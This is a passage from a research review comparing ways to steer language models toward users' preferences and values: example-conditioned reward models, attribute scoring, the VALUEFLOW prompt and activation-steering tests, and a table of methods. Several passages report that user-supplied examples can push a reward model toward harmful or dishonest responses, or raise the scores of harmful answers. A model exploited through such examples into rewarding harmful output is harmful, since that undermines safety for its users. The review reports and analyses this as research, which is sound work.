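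To teach the model to use examples, the researchers gave it between 1 and 16 of them with each training comparison. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the preferred response toward 100%. They added a penalty for certainty that gets weaker as the number of examples grows. With this penalty, the training loss is lowest when the probability of the preferred response is

$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

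where $N$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the main setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, the ideal probability is 91.7% with one example and 99.4% with 16. The model therefore learns to be less certain when it has seen little of what someone prefers.

The most direct test of steerability reversed the labels, so that the examples favoured more harmful or dishonest responses. With enough examples, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a much weaker response in their label-swapping test, but their models were much smaller.

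A second test reversed only some of the examples. If 30% were reversed, the reward model was supposed to reverse its choices on 30% of new comparisons about moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, it missed the intended share by an average of 7.6 percentage points. It did better than an LLM judge of the same size at every number of examples tested.

Users may not want a reward model to match the share of cases in which they chose the safer response. Someone who chose it in 70% of cases may have been careless in some of the others, or may have had good reasons for those exceptions. A reward model that picked the riskier response in 30% of new cases would match the share but could still pick it in the wrong cases.

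### What the extra accuracy means

Hong and colleagues instead emphasize that their reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, safety, code and maths, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. The table compares their model with two ordinary reward models that received the same examples.

| Reward model | No examples | 1 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' model | – | 60.5% | 67.6% | 70.8% |
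| Skywork's ordinary reward model | 70.2% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| GRM | 68.2% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 64.9% |

The ordinary models got worse with examples, so examples don't help a reward model that wasn't trained to use them. But the new model needed 64 examples to match Skywork's model with none, and its 0.6-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs. RM-Bench also has the same correct answers for every user, so the 10-point rise shows that the model learns from examples, not that it adapts to different people.

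The models in the table also differ in size and starting language model. It is fairer to compare versions of the new reward model that share the same starting model, data and examples. With 32 examples, a version with the ordinary training loss missed the intended share of reversed choices by an average of 26 percentage points. The full method reduced this error to 10 points. Without the penalty for certainty, the error was 25 points, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

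In another test, Hong and colleagues mixed examples in which the preferred response answered a harmless request with examples in which it refused a harmful one. More examples of answering made the reward model more accurate on requests that a model should answer, but less accurate on those it should refuse. A user whose examples lower the scores of unnecessary refusals could therefore also raise the scores of harmful answers. The researchers recommend restricting who can supply examples and keeping safety filters that the examples can't change.

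They also used the reward model to train a language model, but only on maths. When the new reward model guided the training with examples of correct and incorrect solutions, the language model scored 53.8% on a set of maths problems, compared with 51.4% with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the answers. The advantage is fragile, because the language model scored only 50.2% when the new reward model had a stronger penalty. Correct answers in maths are the same for everyone, so this is weak evidence that the method would help train a model to suit individual users.

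The main drawback in use is longer inputs, because the model has to read the examples with every response it scores. The larger uncertainty is where the examples would come from. In these tests they came from datasets with a fairly consistent standard, rather than from an individual. A real user's first 64 choices might cover recipes, work emails and a family argument, and be of little use for predicting what she wants next.

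*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that write responses. It distinguishes examples that bring out what a model has already learned from examples that should override its default predictions, such as one person's unusual ratings. Ordinary post-training helped with the first kind but made models less able to follow the second. The paper proposes training on a large collection of tasks in which the examples define what the model should produce, including individual people's judgments. Models trained this way were often more steerable on new datasets than both pretrained and ordinary post-trained models.

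### Scoring each attribute before choosing

Some users could state what they want directly instead of giving examples. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe each user by a target between 0 and 1 for every attribute, such as high care and low respect for authority. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, chooses between existing answers in three steps:

1. For each attribute, a language model gets a definition, the question, all the answers and five similar questions whose answers already have scores. These examples cover the whole range of scores, so they work as a marking guide.
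2. The model explains its reasoning and scores every answer on that attribute. It sees the answers together, which lets it compare them.
3. A program calculates the distance between each answer's scores and the user's target, then picks the closest answer.

The language model never sees the target. If the scores are as follows, the program would choose answer B for a user who wants high care and low authority (1, 0), and answer A for one who wants both high (1, 1):

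| | Care | Authority | Distance from (1, 0) | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Adams and colleagues tested this on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. One contains chatbot replies to moral questions, with labels for six moral foundations, including care, fairness and authority. The other, HelpSteer2, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For comparison, they described the target in the system prompt and had the same language model choose an answer directly.

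| Dataset | Model | Target in the prompt | Scores for each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

HelpSteer2 has two answers per question, so guessing would score 50%. Even the best result is little more than a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The smaller models were only 55% to 56% accurate when tested on every possible target, with one attempt per score.

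Each row compares the two methods on the same model and targets. The scored examples alone don't seem to explain the difference, because adding examples of correct choices to the prompted method hardly changed its accuracy, and lowered it in three of four cases. Part of the scoring method's advantage probably comes from the model's defaults. When the target asked for low scores on everything, the prompted model was poor at choosing the worse answer, while the scoring method did about as well as on high targets.

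But the test also favours the scoring method by design. The correct answer is the one whose human labels are closest to the target, and the method uses the same distance rule. The prompted model has to infer from a description how to weigh the attributes. A user might care far more about correctness than about length, and nobody asked users which answer they would choose.

Many of the targets are also things few people would ask for, such as incorrect or incoherent answers. Including these is a useful check on whether a model can go against its defaults, but it makes the average accuracy a poor estimate of how much actual users would benefit.

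The method can't cause side effects in the text because it only chooses between finished answers. It needs a separate prompt for each attribute, so five attributes with five attempts at each take 25 model calls per question, compared with five for the prompted method. But a system can save the scores and reuse them for any number of users, while the prompted method has to start again for each new target. The method therefore suits a company that shows the same set of answers to many people better than a chatbot that writes a new answer every time.

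### Steering several values at once

Choosing between answers doesn't help if none of them expresses the user's values. *VALUEFLOW* tests whether models can write such answers, mostly with prompts that describe a person who values or rejects something, either strongly or slightly. Ten models, nearly all from 2025, answered 500 questions. A judge model then used the ranking method to score the answers from −10 to 10.

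Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 moved furthest, while Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, especially when told to reject a value. The same version of Gemma 3 was also the judge, so its own score should be read with some caution.

Telling a model to reject a value's components sometimes worked better than telling it to reject the value itself. When *VALUEFLOW* told a model to reject conformity, the model's answers still scored 4.7 in favour of conformity. Telling it to reject conformity's two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, lowered the score to −1.7. For humility, though, rejecting the components worked less well, with a score of 4.0 compared with 2.5 for rejecting the value directly.

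The side effects appeared when a prompt gave several values. Models combined similar values roughly as requested, but opposed values interfered with each other. For example, when told to reject both conformity and hedonism, models often moved sharply away from one and barely changed on the other. When the prompt gave five values, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the answer. A strong emphasis on universalism (concern for all people and nature) could lower conformity even when the prompt also asked for more conformity.

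A user whose profile lists more than one strong value, such as tradition and independence, may get an answer that reflects only one of them. In Schwartz's theory, values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, so some of these changes are expected. But the theory doesn't imply that one of the two should disappear, and many people hold both.

Negative targets also led to more refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them. Qwen3-32B agreed to play the part but then chose to give its savings to charity. The wording of the question partly explains this answer, because someone could neglect their family and still donate to strangers.

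The effect of a prompt fades over a long conversation. *VALUEFLOW* prompted Gemma 3 and Qwen3-32B to take a strong position for or against benevolence, then asked them 100 questions without repeating the prompt. Their answers gradually drifted toward neutral, slightly faster when the prompt had told the model to reject benevolence. Repeating the prompt might prevent this, though it would make the input longer, but the experiment didn't test it.

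### Changing activations instead of the prompt

Activation steering could avoid the need for reminders because it acts on the model every time the model produces a token. *VALUEFLOW* used an existing form of activation steering called persona vectors, replacing the original personality traits with definitions of Schwartz's values. It added and subtracted each value's vector at a range of strengths in Qwen3-32B.

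Activation steering shifted some values but gave limited control overall, even though the researchers reported the largest shift at any steering strength, which favors the method. They also trained a small add-on to translate a value's numerical representation into a signal the language model could use, but its effect was also weak.

Qwen3-32B was also one of the ten models tested with prompts, and it responded moderately well to them. Comparing both methods on the same model is more useful than comparing them across different models. But the comparison covers only one model and a simple version of each technique, so it doesn't settle the disagreement in the literature about whether prompts or activations work better. The side effects of the two methods also can't be compared, because the results show only how far the intended value moved and not what happened to other values or to the quality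 of the writing.

### Choosing a method

The methods also differ in what a developer has to know about the user and what access to the model they need:

| Method | Information about the user | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description in words | Ability to write a prompt | Slightly longer input |
| Best-of-N | A target and a way to score each attribute | Repeated requests | N responses for each one used |
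| Reinforcement learning | Targets and a way to score each attribute | The model's weights | Many trial responses, once |
| Reward model with examples | The user's past choices | A reward model trained for this | Long input for every score |
| Attribute scoring | A target for each attribute | A language model and some scored answers | A prompt for each attribute |
| Activation steering | Which values to change, and how much | The model's internal activations | Finding a direction and strength for each value |

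A chatbot user who wants short, warm answers that respect tradition would naturally start with a prompt, since she can describe all three qualities in a sentence. If the answers are too long, a program can count the words and trigger another attempt. Respect for tradition is harder to check, so best-of-N or further training would depend on a reward model that scores answers by what she means by it.

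None of these studies compares all the methods on the same users and requests. A fair test would also give each method the same number of model calls. With 25 calls per question, for example, a developer could generate 25 drafts, generate five drafts and check each one four times, or score five attributes five times each.
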